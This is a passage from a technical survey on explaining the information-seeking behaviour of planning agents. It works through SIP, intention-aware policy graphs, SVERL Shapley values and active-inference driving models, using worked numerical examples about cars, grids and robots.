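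### Driving systems without an explicit belief

The test car's planner stores a belief and a value for every action. Some driving systems from 2025 and 2026 instead learn to turn camera images directly into steering and speed, and may store neither.

The missing belief is the smaller problem, because Meta-CDQL, the neural-network version of SIP, can learn its own summary of what the agent has seen. But it also requires the action values of the policy that drives the car, a simulator, and a program that generates plausible true states from the car's observations so far. For a system that drives from camera images, the simulator would have to produce realistic images.

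A network that learns by copying human drivers has no action values, because nobody gave it rewards. Developers could choose rewards and train a second network to estimate the values. VoI calculated from these estimates would measure what information is worth under those rewards, which may have little to do with why the first network waits.

IoI with unadapted probing is easier to apply because it needs only the probabilities of the system's actions with and without the revealed feature. But a network that receives only images has no separate input for revealing that the light is green. Developers could give it a clearer picture of the light. If the car then moved off, they would not know whether the picture had removed the network's uncertainty or the network was reacting to some other change in the image.

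SIP would be easier to use on a system that learns to interpret images but still plans with a belief, because developers could reveal features directly to the planner. Researchers are still working on such designs. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) study POMDPs with image observations in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, which opens with the example of an automated vehicle approaching an intersection.

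### Reading intentions from recorded driving

Another approach looks only at what the vehicle does and ignores the system's inner workings. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied it to 830 recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes that last about 20 seconds each.

They described each moment by eleven features, such as the vehicle's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is nearby. They also sorted its movements into actions such as braking and turning left. They then built a policy graph from these data, in which each node is a situation and each link gives the probability that the vehicle takes an action and ends up in another situation.

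Next, they wrote a list of desires that might explain the driving. Each desire pairs a set of situations with the actions that would fulfil it. For example, the desire to let a pedestrian cross applies when the vehicle is moving and has a crosswalk and a pedestrian in front of it. Braking or stopping fulfils that desire. The vehicle's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will reach such a situation and take one of those actions. If a vehicle brakes at once with probability 0.7, and otherwise reaches a second situation where it brakes half the time, its intention is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

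Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the vehicle when this probability is at least 0.5. They then report how often they can do so, and how likely the vehicle is to fulfil the desire when they do:

| Desire | How often they attribute the intention | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
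| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Most of the 75.7% comes from the desire to keep to a lane, which describes ordinary driving. The probability of fulfilment cannot fall below 50%, because Montese and colleagues count an intention only when that probability is at least 0.5. The totals imply that at least 5.9 of the 6.2 percentage points for unsafe desires overlap with safe ones. A vehicle can keep to its lane while ignoring a stop sign, so finding an intention does not show which desire explains the action.

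The method revealed some problems in the data. In the night-time scenes, the vehicle never showed an intention to approach a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vision system or the labels may be at fault, or that the night drives took place where there were no stop signs. In another scene, an intention to change lanes appeared too late because part of a lane divider was missing from the map.

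In the same scene, an incomplete list of desires probably led to a wrong explanation. Another car cut in without signalling, and the vehicle braked. According to the graph, it braked because this furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of increasing that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues think the vehicle probably braked to avoid an obstacle, but they had not listed this desire.

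Montese and colleagues had not included any information-seeking desire either. The graph also could not be used to identify the test car's pause at the green light. The nuScenes map does not record the colour of traffic lights, so waiting at a red light and waiting just after it has turned green can be the same node. For the desire to approach a traffic light, they treat every light as red. This desire applies only while the vehicle is moving, so it does not cover a vehicle that has already stopped.

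A developer could add a desire to get a better view. The nuScenes data record how much of each object is visible, so the graph could include situations where something blocks the view of a junction, and edging forward could be the action that fulfils the desire. But a driver may also edge forward to persuade others to give way, and the graph would represent both kinds of driver in the same way. It doesn't record what drivers know, so it cannot show whether knowing more would have changed their behaviour.

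In a later paper, *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out that the intention score also mixes how much an agent wants something with how easy it is to achieve. Suppose one driver always tries to merge and succeeds 40% of the time, while another tries only half the time but succeeds in 80% of attempts. Both have an intention of 0.4. Montese is working on a second score, the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that one desire. This would be 0.4 for the first driver and 0.8 for the second, who evidently has other priorities. She also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that include language models.

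The new score could help explain the car's behavior at the traffic light. If the car could cross but waits, its intention to cross would be lower than it could reach, and the gap would show that something other than crossing was influencing it. But the gap could be the same whether the car was checking the light or giving a pedestrian extra time.

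## Hiding what a trained agent can see

SIP gives an agent information it lacks and measures what changes. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek proposed an opposite test, SVERL, which takes away information the agent has. They rebuilt and extended it in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025).

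SVERL applies to a trained agent that chooses its actions based on the features it observes. An analyst hides some of those features, works out how the agent would then act, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in behaviour among the features.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues separate a feature's effects on behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (the reward it actually earns) and predictions (someone's estimate of that reward). In their example, a car follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, but turning left would have been just as short, so the arrow affects the car's behaviour but not its outcome. The distance on the sign helps a bystander predict how much reward the car will earn, even if the car ignores the distance.

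Each of the three needs a rule for what happens when the agent knows only a group C of the features. For behaviour, the rule is to average the agent's policy over all the states that would look the same:

π_C(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

Here s is the true state, s_C is the part of it the agent can still see, and π(s′, a) is the probability that the trained agent takes action a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of times that the true state is s′ when the agent sees s_C. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy limited to the features in C comes closer to the original policy, measured by the average squared difference in action probabilities.

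For outcomes, the agent follows π_C whenever it is in state s and its original policy everywhere else. The analyst then calculates the reward it can expect from s. For predictions, the agent's policy does not change, and the analyst averages the estimated values v̂ of the states that look the same:

v̂_C(s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) v̂(s′)

### A small grid in numbers

Both papers include a small grid environment. An agent starts with equal probability on square 1 or square 2, which is just east of it. Squares 3 and 4 lie north of square 2, and the goal is north of square 4. Each action gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The best policy is to go east from square 1 and north from the others. The agent sees two features, its x-coordinate (east–west) and its y-coordinate (north–south).

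The agent passes through squares 2, 3 and 4 on every trip, but through square 1 on only half of them, so it spends 1/7 of its time on square 1 and 2/7 on each of the others. The table is for square 1. Its action probabilities and outcomes are from the 2025 paper, and the other figures follow from the same rules.

| Square 1 | Nothing known | Only x known | Only y known | Both known | Credit to x | Credit to y |
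|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going east | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Outcome: expected reward | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction: estimated reward | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |

If the agent knows neither coordinate, it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise walks into the wall to the north. It needs seven attempts on average to leave the square, which gives −7. It can then expect 7 from square 2, for a total of 0. If it knows y, it can narrow its position to square 1 or 2. It then goes east with probability 1/3 and needs three attempts on average, for a total of 4. If it knows x, it can tell that it is in square 1, because it never visits the other square in that column.

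The prediction credits are negative because square 1 is further from the goal than the other squares. Each coordinate lowers a bystander's estimate of the reward but raises the agent's actual reward.

Partial knowledge can also make the agent do worse. On square 2, it can expect 6.83 if it knows neither coordinate but only 6.5 if it knows y, because knowing y makes it more likely to go east, into a wall. The credit is 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y.

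The 2023 paper also hides features on every square at once and averages the result over the squares the agent visits. It reports credits of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, but recalculating them from the rules above gives 0.86 and 0.36. Swapping the weights of squares 1 and 2 gives exactly the printed figures, so they may be wrong, but x gets more credit than y either way.

Even correct credits are easy to misread. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues explained at length, and plausibly, why the taxi's y-coordinate mattered more to its performance than its x-coordinate. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two, and that x mattered more. They now warn that the credits do not show causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that developers should test any explanation based on them.

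### Do value functions explain performance?

Earlier researchers often applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will earn. Beechey and colleagues argue that this explains the estimate and not the agent's performance, because the value function assumes that the agent can still see everything.

Their first example is a grid in which the best action is always north. Two squares have a value of 8 and two have a value of 9, and the agent visits all four equally often, so the estimate is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. On a square worth 8, learning y lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is known, so the y-coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 from that square even if it could see neither coordinate, so the coordinates contribute nothing to its performance.

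The second example is a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. A perfect agent always draws, so every position has a value of 0 and every square gets a prediction credit of 0. In the example position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. An agent that could not see those marks might fail to block the line and so lose. SVERL's outcome credits are highest for the two squares with those marks.

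The two examples show that a feature can affect the estimate without affecting the performance, and vice versa, so neither kind of credit can substitute for the other. The 2023 paper also claims that explanations based on the value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent", which is too strong. In a dice game in the 2025 paper, a die gets a negative prediction credit if and only if the best policy is to roll it again. The two kinds of credit can therefore be closely related in a particular task, but a developer cannot assume that they are.

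The objection does not apply to SIP's VoI, even though VoI is also a difference between values. A POMDP agent acts on its belief, so changing the belief changes both the actions and the value. SVERL's prediction formula instead averages the values of an agent that sees everything, much like the fully informed values that set an upper limit on VoI.

### Ways to treat a missing feature

A trained policy needs a full set of features, so an analyst who hides one must choose what the policy receives instead. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and the methods differ widely on this choice.

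The road signs show how much depends on it. The car meets two signs, one with a right arrow and 10 miles and one with a left arrow and 2 miles. Suppose that its program reads only the arrow. There are two simple ways to write it:

- Program A turns right if the arrow points right, and otherwise turns left.
- Program B turns left if the arrow points left, and otherwise turns right.

The programs behave identically at every real sign. The table shows the probability of turning right at the first sign. The table's placeholder is a blank, which neither program was written to handle.

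| Treatment | Nothing known | Only arrow known | Only distance known | Both known | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over matching states | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average as if features were independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Placeholder, program A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Placeholder, program B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

**Averaging over matching states** is SVERL's usual rule. It assumes that the known features carry information about the hidden ones. The car sees 10 miles only at the first sign, so the direction of the arrow can be inferred from the distance. The distance therefore gets half the credit, although neither program reads it. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging this way is the only treatment consistent with the axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it to infer a hidden feature, but it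 does not show that the agent would make the same inference.

The results also depend on where the agent usually goes. If the agent in the small grid always started on square 1, it would visit squares 1 to 4 equally often. The outcome credits on square 1 would then halve, from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, even though the policy and the grid were the same.

**Averaging as if features were independent** fills in hidden features with values from randomly chosen states. A feature the policy never uses always gets a credit of zero, which some researchers prefer. But the resulting combinations may be impossible. Here, half of the fill-ins pair a left arrow with 10 miles, a sign that does not exist. A neural network will still produce an action for it, but that action may be meaningless. The two kinds of averaging agree when the features are independent.

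**A placeholder** works only if the policy treats it as "unknown". Without suitable training, nothing ensures this, so the credits depend on arbitrary details of how someone wrote the program.

A placeholder does work if a separate model learns what it means. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and train a second network to predict its action probabilities from partly masked states. The network minimises the average of

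[π(s, a) − π̂(s, a | C)]²

where π̂ is its prediction. States that look the same after masking can have different action probabilities, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean. A perfectly trained network would therefore give the same answer as averaging over matching states.

This makes SVERL practical for larger problems. In a code-breaking game with 53 states, the errors fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but the exact answers for that version can't feasibly be computed, so the credits may still be wrong. The data must come from the current policy. When Beechey and Şimşek used data from earlier stages of the agent's training, the errors grew, and reweighting the data removed only part of the increase.

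**Retraining without the feature** assumes that the agent can adapt to its absence. Beechey and colleagues reject retraining as a way to explain the existing agent. Training may fail when the agent can see too little, and a retrained agent solves a different problem. If the original agent performed poorly, the retrained one might even get more reward with fewer features.

The small grid shows how far retraining and averaging can differ. With both coordinates visible, the agent earns an average of 6.5 over its two starting squares. If an analyst hides them everywhere and averages the old policy, this falls to 3. A blind agent that plans again can earn 6 from either start by going east once and then north three times. The first move takes it from square 1 to square 2, or into a wall if it started on square 2, so it is then certain to be on square 2. The coordinates are therefore worth 3.5 to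 the averaged agent but only 0.5 to one that replans.

Retraining also requires hiding the feature in every state that could look the same without it. If the coordinates were blank only on square 1, the agent would learn that a blank means square 1 and go east whenever it saw one. It would lose nothing, so both coordinates would get an outcome credit of zero.

### What hiding shows about information-seeking

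SVERL credits features of the current state, including clues the agent has already collected, but not the information its next action will reveal. Beechey and colleagues test it on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent has three guesses, loses 1 point for each wrong one, and gets clues after each. In their example, it guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. It then guesses BA, and SVERL gives most of the credit for this second guess to the clue from the first.

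On the opening move, every feature has an outcome credit of 0 because all first guesses are equally good. These credits leave out the value of the clues that follow. With the clues, the agent can expect a total of −1. If they were blank and it learned only whether the game had ended, it could expect −1.5, so the clues are worth 0.5.

In the Minesweeper example, the agent opens squares on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines, and each safe square shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. The same square receives the highest outcome credit in two successive positions. Beechey and colleagues attribute this to the square's number, which is the only clue that shows where the second mine is.

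This makes sense for the second position, where the number is visible. In the first position, the agent is about to open the square and can see only that it is closed, so the credit cannot come from the number underneath. Beechey and colleagues found that, in the same two positions, seeing that a square is closed makes the agent more likely to open it, which is a more plausible source of the credit. The result does not show that the agent opened the square to get the clue.

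Averaging an old policy also cannot make the agent search for the missing information, unless it already searched in some state that looks the same. In the earlier example, a truck hides a traffic light from a car. Suppose the rewards and the 0.8 probability of green are unchanged, but the car was trained with no truck in the way. It learned to go on green and take the other road on red, and never had a reason to edge forward.

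| Car | What it does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the colour | Goes on green, takes the other road on red | 8 |
| Colour hidden, old policy averaged | Goes with probability 0.8, takes the other road with probability 0.2 | −9.6 |
| Colour hidden, policy replanned | Edges forward, then chooses | 6 |

The averaged car drives through red lights at random because it copies the mixture of actions it used to take. Only the replanned car looks for the colour. Hiding the colour reduces the expected reward by 17.6 for the averaged car and by 2 for the replanned one. A developer needs the first figure to judge how much the present software depends on the feature, and the second to decide whether to remove a sensor and retrain the car.

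SIP offers a similar choice between unadapted probing, which keeps the old policy as SVERL does, and fixed-length probing, which lets the agent replan. At the crossroads, keeping the old policy made the revealed information look less valuable. When information is removed, keeping the old policy makes it look more valuable, because an agent that replanned could often manage without it.

When an agent's policy stays the same, revealing information to it is usually safer than hiding information from it. A POMDP policy has an action for every belief, including certainty, so the car behind the truck can follow its existing policy if someone tells it the colour of the light. But a car that has always seen the light has no rule for acting under uncertainty, so the analyst has to invent one.

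SVERL can still be informative about an agent that learned to gather information. Suppose a car was trained behind the truck, so its light reading is always blank at first and it learned to edge forward. Half of its decisions then follow a blank reading. If an analyst hides the reading, the averaged policy edges forward with probability 0.5, so the blank reading gets a credit of 0.5 for that action. The credit correctly identifies the blank reading as the trigger. But it would be the same if the car had learned to edge forward on a blank reading for some other reason, such as to let a driver behind it pass.

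To tell these reasons apart, a developer would have to hide what the car sees after it edges forward and let it replan, as in the tiger problem. Beechey and Şimşek say that their approximation also applies to partially observable settings, but their main experiments do not include one. They also leave user studies to future work.

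## A driver approaching a hidden hazard: scoring information and progress separately

SIP and SVERL both change what an agent knows and then measure how much its behaviour depended on that knowledge. Some decision models give each plan one score for progress and another for information, and choose the plan with the highest total. With these models, it seems possible to explain an action by reading off the two scores, without changing what the agent knows.

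One family of such models comes from active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which agents act to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) uses the theory to model how people drive when they can't see everything that matters. Half of the team works at the automated-driving company Waymo, and one proposed use of the model is to simulate human drivers when testing automated cars.

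### The two parts of the score

In this model, a plan π is a fixed sequence of actions. Its expected free energy is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

where s stands for the future states and o for the future observations. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G, which is the one with the highest sum of pragmatic and epistemic value.

The pragmatic value is E[ln P(o)]. P expresses the agent's preferences, although it looks like a prediction. The more the agent wants an observation, the higher its probability under P. For example, the simulated driver's preferred speeds follow a bell curve centred on the speed limit of 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Driving at v m/s therefore scores (v − 10)² / 2 less than driving at the limit, so driving at 7 m/s scores 4.5 less.

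The epistemic value is the expected information gain. Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state before an observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the belief has changed.

Suppose the driver assigns probability 0.2 to a pedestrian standing behind a parked bus. If the driver looks and sees one, the belief changes by ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the space is empty, it changes by ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22 nats. The expected information gain from a clear look is therefore 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50 nats.

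The driver also prefers the centre of a lane 3 m wide, and being half a metre from the centre loses 0.41. Conflicts with a pedestrian have a very large negative score. We can set it at −100, the value at which Engström and colleagues cap the score for leaving the lane in some of their graphs. Suppose that a driver at 10 m/s cannot stop if someone steps out, that a driver at 7 m/s can, and that moving half a metre to the left gives a clear view behind the bus. Ignoring the preference for gentle acceleration, the scores for one step of the plan are:

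| Option | Speed | Lane position | Risk of conflict | Epistemic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Slow to 7 m/s, stay in the centre | −4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Slow to 7 m/s, move left | −4.5 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.50 | −4.4 |

The driver slows down because of the pragmatic value and moves left because of the epistemic value. If fog made the view only 80% reliable, the information gain would fall to 0.13, and the driver would still slow down but stay in the centre.

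### What the simulated driver did

Engström and colleagues ran four versions of this scene, with plans that looked four seconds ahead:

| Simulation | Driver's belief that a pedestrian is there | Can move sideways | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20% | No | Slowed down, saw after about 3 s that nobody was there, sped up |
| 1b | 0% | No | Stayed close to 10 m/s |
| 1c | 20% | Yes | Slowed down and moved left, saw after about 2 s that nobody was there, sped up |
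| 1d | 0% | Yes | Drove straight on without slowing down |

No pedestrian was present in any of the runs, but the assumed chance of one was 20%. The drivers in 1b and 1d were therefore wrong to feel certain, and Engström and colleagues compare them to novice and drunk drivers. The researchers attribute the slowing in 1a entirely to pragmatic value. Driving forward eventually let the driver see behind the bus, but the driver would have gone forward anyway.

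In a second scenario, the driver wants to look at a phone. While the driver looks away, small random steering errors accumulate and the driver becomes less certain of the car's position in the lane. Because the driver prefers looking at the phone, each look at the road reduces pragmatic value by about 7 units. The driver looks up when the expected information, together with the risk of leaving the lane, outweighs that loss.

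Over ten runs of 30 seconds, the driver with a phone drove more slowly than one without, wandered more within the lane and made more large steering corrections. When Engström and colleagues narrowed the lane from 3 m to 2.5 m, the driver slowed down further and looked away more often but for shorter periods.

These changes go in the same direction as those in earlier studies of real drivers. In one experiment, people drove with a visor that blocked their view until they chose to open it, and they opened it sooner at higher speeds. But Engström and colleagues compared only the direction of the effects, and they set the model's preferences by hand instead of fitting them to human data.

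The phone scenario also exposed a weakness in defining preferences over observations. A driver who is looking away does not observe the car's position, so the model cannot score it. Engström and colleagues had to add a signal, similar to a rumble strip, that alerts the driver when the car leaves the lane. They suggest that a later version could define preferences over states instead.

### Does the epistemic term explain the move?

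In the model, the move left in 1c almost certainly comes from the epistemic term. A fixed sequence of actions cannot include an instruction like "speed up if the space is empty", so seeing the space sooner does not improve a plan's pragmatic value. Moving left does not make the driver safer either, because the model defines a conflict by the distance along the road. A real driver who moves left also leaves more room for a pedestrian, so an onlooker could not tell whether the driver moved to see better or to leave that room.

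A run without the epistemic term would test this directly, but Engström and colleagues do not report one. Simulation 1d is not a substitute, because under any theory, including one in which the driver only maximises reward, a driver who is certain that nobody is there has no reason to look.

Even if the term causes the move, the information may not be useful. Suppose the bus may instead hide a locked bicycle, again with probability 0.2. The bicycle cannot enter the road, so the driver has no reason to slow down and the value of information (VoI) is zero. But if the model includes the bicycle as a hidden feature, moving left still has an epistemic value of 0.50, which exceeds the loss of 0.41, so the driver would leave the centre of the lane to find out whether the bicycle is there. Leaving the bicycle out of the model would prevent this, but then the modeller would be deciding which information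 matters.

Information gain can also fall when the information becomes more useful. Suppose moving left lets the driver see behind the bus a second sooner and, if nobody is there, return to 10 m/s at once. Each 0.2-second step at 7 m/s loses 4.5, so avoiding five of them saves 22.5.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Information gain | Expected saving from seeing a second sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 18.0 |
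| 0.05 | 0.20 | 21.4 |

At a probability of 0.05, the driver should still slow down, because maintaining speed has an expected loss of 100 × 0.05 = 5 from the risk of conflict, while slowing down loses only 4.5. Looking is worth more than before because the space is more likely to be empty. But the information gain is now less than the 0.41 lost by moving over, so in a one-step comparison the driver stays behind the bus.

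The simulations may not have used the exact information gain. Engström and colleagues report that positions with a view behind the bus had about 75 more units of epistemic value than positions without one. If the probability that a pedestrian is there is 0.2, one look can provide at most 0.50 nats about whether one is. Counting the same look again at all 20 steps of a four-second plan would bring the total to at most 10 nats.

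They estimated the entropy from samples and represented an absent pedestrian by a position far away, such as −1,000, which may have inflated the result. Standing still for one step loses 50 units on the speed preference. If 75 is the value for one step, one look at an empty space would outweigh that loss.

The division into two terms is not unique either. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives another standard way to split the same total:

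−G = −(risk) − (ambiguity)

Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be if the agent knew the state. The simulated driver sees perfectly whenever the view is clear, so the ambiguity is zero. All the benefit of moving left therefore counts as reduced risk, because the driver then expects observations closer to those it prefers. The driver behaves identically under both splits, but only one has a term for information. Anyone explaining the behavior should therefore state which split they are using and why.

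### Information that cannot change a decision

*Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2022) studies the difference between information gain and useful information. In its model, an automated car must interact with another driver whose altruism, α, it does not know. At α = 0 the other driver cares only about their own reward, and at α = 1 only about the car's.

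In one example, the car chooses A1 or A2 and the other driver responds with B1 or B2. The first number in each cell is the car's reward and the second is the other driver's:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5, −4 | −2, 1 |
| A2 | 1, −4 | 0, 1 |

If the car chooses A1, the other driver values B1 at −4(1 − α) + 5α = 9α − 4 and B2 at (1 − α) − 2α = 1 − 3α. They therefore choose B1 if α is above 5/12. If the car chooses A2, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/6. Each response tells the car on which side of the threshold α lies. (The paper's discussion swaps the two thresholds at one point, but its numerical results are correct.)

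Researchers often encourage exploration by adding the information gain to the reward. Geary and colleagues propose adding what they call the expected reward gain instead. They first add up the expected rewards of all the car's actions:

F(b) = Σₐ E[R(a, α)]

The expected reward gain is the average size of the change in F after the car sees the response. The table compares both measures with the VoI of the response, which is how much the response would improve the car's next choice. The VoI figures follow from the same rewards but are not from the paper.

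| What the car knows about α | Action | Information gain (nats) | Expected reward gain | VoI of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | A1 | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.83 |
| Between 0 and 1 | A2 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Between 5/12 and 1 | A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/12 and 1 | A2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |

Suppose the car starts out knowing nothing about α, chooses A1, and the other driver responds with B1. The car now knows that α is above 5/12, so A1 will always earn 5. A2 can never earn more than 1, so learning more about α cannot change the car's decision. But the information gain from A2 has risen from 0.45 to 0.60. The probability that the other driver would respond to A2 with B1 has risen from 1/6 to 2/7, which makes the response harder to predict and so more informative.

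The expected reward gain from A2 falls from 1.25 to 0.41. Geary and colleagues use the term "information sufficiency" for this property, in which the incentive to explore fades once the agent knows enough to get its reward. The incentive does not disappear here, because F includes the rewards of actions the car would never choose. For the same reason, the initial gain of 1.25 is too high. The car would choose A1 next however the other driver responded to A2, so learning the response has no value.

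Whether a useless information gain changes the car's behaviour depends on the size of the rewards. After the first response, A1 is worth 5 and A2 is worth 0.29. Adding the information gain raises A2 only to 0.88, so the car still chooses A1. If every reward were ten times smaller, the best policy would be the same, but A1 would be worth 0.5 and A2 would be worth 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63. The car would then choose A2, giving up its best reward for information it could not use. The expected reward gain would not cause this mistake, because it would shrink along with the rewards.

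### The information term as a correction

Wei, who also worked on the driving model, gives a reason to use the epistemic term despite these problems. He starts from an open-loop planner that updates its belief when observations arrive but ignores future observations when it plans, so it undervalues actions that improve its view. The epistemic term partly corrects this.

This is why a driver in the bus scene who considers only fixed plans needs a bonus for moving left. A planner that considered what to do after each possible observation would need no bonus, because it would count the saving from speeding up sooner. The bonus of 0.50 takes the place of that saving but does not estimate its size.

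Wei supports this argument with upper limits on how much reward each planner can lose compared with the best policy:

Loss without the term ≤ ε_π / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max ε_IG / (1 − γ)²

Loss with the term ≤ the same limit − (C + 1) ε_IG / (1 − γ)

Here ε_IG is the average information gain per step under the best policy, and R_max is again the size of the largest reward. C is an upper limit on how many times more often the planner reaches a given belief and action than the best policy does. ε_π measures how far the planner's estimates for the best policy's actions fall below its estimates for the actions it prefers.

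The information term lowers the limit on the loss, but an agent with a lower limit may still lose more. The reduction is also small when rewards are large. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 100, the term removes only about 0.05% of the part of the limit that depends on information.

Wei's proof also relies on strong assumptions:

- **Every step must offer an information gain of at least 2 nats.** This is roughly what an agent gains by finding out which of eight equally likely possibilities is true. A yes-or-no question can never provide more than 0.69 nats, so the hidden pedestrian does not qualify.
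- **The planner with the information term must have an ε_π no higher than the planner without it.** Wei considers this reasonable because the term encourages the agent to look for information, as the best policy does. But it assumes part of the improvement that the comparison is meant to show.
- **An observation must raise the expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information still to be gained.** Wei's formula compares the two for the same action. If the observations occur as often as the agent expects, its updated beliefs average out to its original belief, so the expected reward of a fixed action does not change. The condition then holds only if the observation leaves just as much to learn, on average, as before.

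With these assumptions, the limits are too loose to predict how well a planner will do. If γ = 0.95 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 40. Yet even with the smallest permitted values, C = 1 and ε_IG = 2, the limits are at least 1,520 without the term and 1,440 with it. Wei describes the limits as conservative. They suggest how the term might help, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

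Wei also warns that the term can distract an agent from its task. If the agent's preferences become λ times stronger, it acts as if its reward were

R(b, a) + IG(b, a) / λ

where IG is the information gain. A larger λ makes information count for less, and in the limit the agent pursues reward alone. The developer therefore has to choose the exchange rate between information and progress. Engström and colleagues describe the two as having a common currency, but both being in nats does not settle how much speed a nat of information is worth.

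A newer, recursive form of active inference does plan for what the agent will observe. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that this form can maximise reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard form can do so over only one. Both results assume that the agent knows how the world changes, updates its beliefs exactly and has preferences strong enough to outweigh the information term. Wei points out that the term no longer corrects anything in the recursive form, because the planner already counts the benefits of observing. Any remaining bonus rewards information for its own sake.

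### When knowledge is the goal

Sometimes a developer wants exactly that. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, consider tasks such as surveillance, where the agent should know what is happening in an area. An ordinary POMDP rewards states and actions, so it cannot directly reward being certain. Their extension, the ρPOMDP, makes the reward depend on the belief. One such reward is

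ρ(b) = log₂ |S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a robot has to find out which of four rooms contains an object. The reward is 0 bits when all four are equally likely, 1 bit when two remain and 2 bits when the robot is certain. If it finds three rooms empty, it earns the full 2 bits without ever seeing the object.

Araya-López and colleagues discuss the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a properly defined problem should reward that end. They reply that designers sometimes separate finding information from using it. People who send a robot to explore an area may not know what it will find, so they cannot say in advance what each discovery would be worth.

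Their extension also keeps planning manageable. The reward is convex, and they prove that this makes the value function convex too, as in an ordinary POMDP, so planners such as SARSOP need only a small adaptation. When the reward is curved, as it is here, they approximate it with planes tangent to it at chosen beliefs and bound the resulting error.

For such an agent, seeking information and pursuing a goal are the same thing. If the robot is rewarded once, for its final belief, then telling it where the object is before it has searched any rooms raises its reward by 2 bits, so the VoI equals the information gain. Blanking out the robot's observations would remove all the value of searching. This would show that the robot searches for information, but not that it has any other goal.

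Active inference also needs adjusting for these tasks. Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts (2025), in *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference*, point out that its preferences concern observations, so a developer cannot directly ask for certainty about the state. For example, someone who sends a robot to inspect a gas meter wants to know the reading, whatever it is. Walraven and colleagues add a term to the expected free energy that encourages the agent to reduce its uncertainty, and they report that agents using it gathered information successfully in experiments.

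Giving all observations the same preference would not be enough, because the standard score then reduces to information gain, which rewards the agent for learning but not for staying informed. A robot that already knows the meter reading gains nothing by looking again. A reward for certainty, like the one Araya-López and colleagues use, is instead highest when the agent has nothing left to learn.

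Walraven and colleagues also describe an earlier approach, POMDP-IR, that keeps an ordinary reward and adds actions for guessing the state. In the four-room example, the robot could earn 1 for naming the correct room. Before it searches, its guess has a 0.25 probability of being right, so learning the location would be worth 0.75. Searching is now a means to a correct guess, so the distinction between information-seeking and goal-seeking actions applies again.

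## A robot that enters a side room: answering "why not the other way?"

A robot in an unfamiliar university building has to reach a point 100 metres away that it cannot yet see. An observer expects it to follow the hallway, but it enters a classroom. The observer wants to know why the robot did not take the hallway, and a list of scores for information and progress would not answer that directly. Researchers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation.

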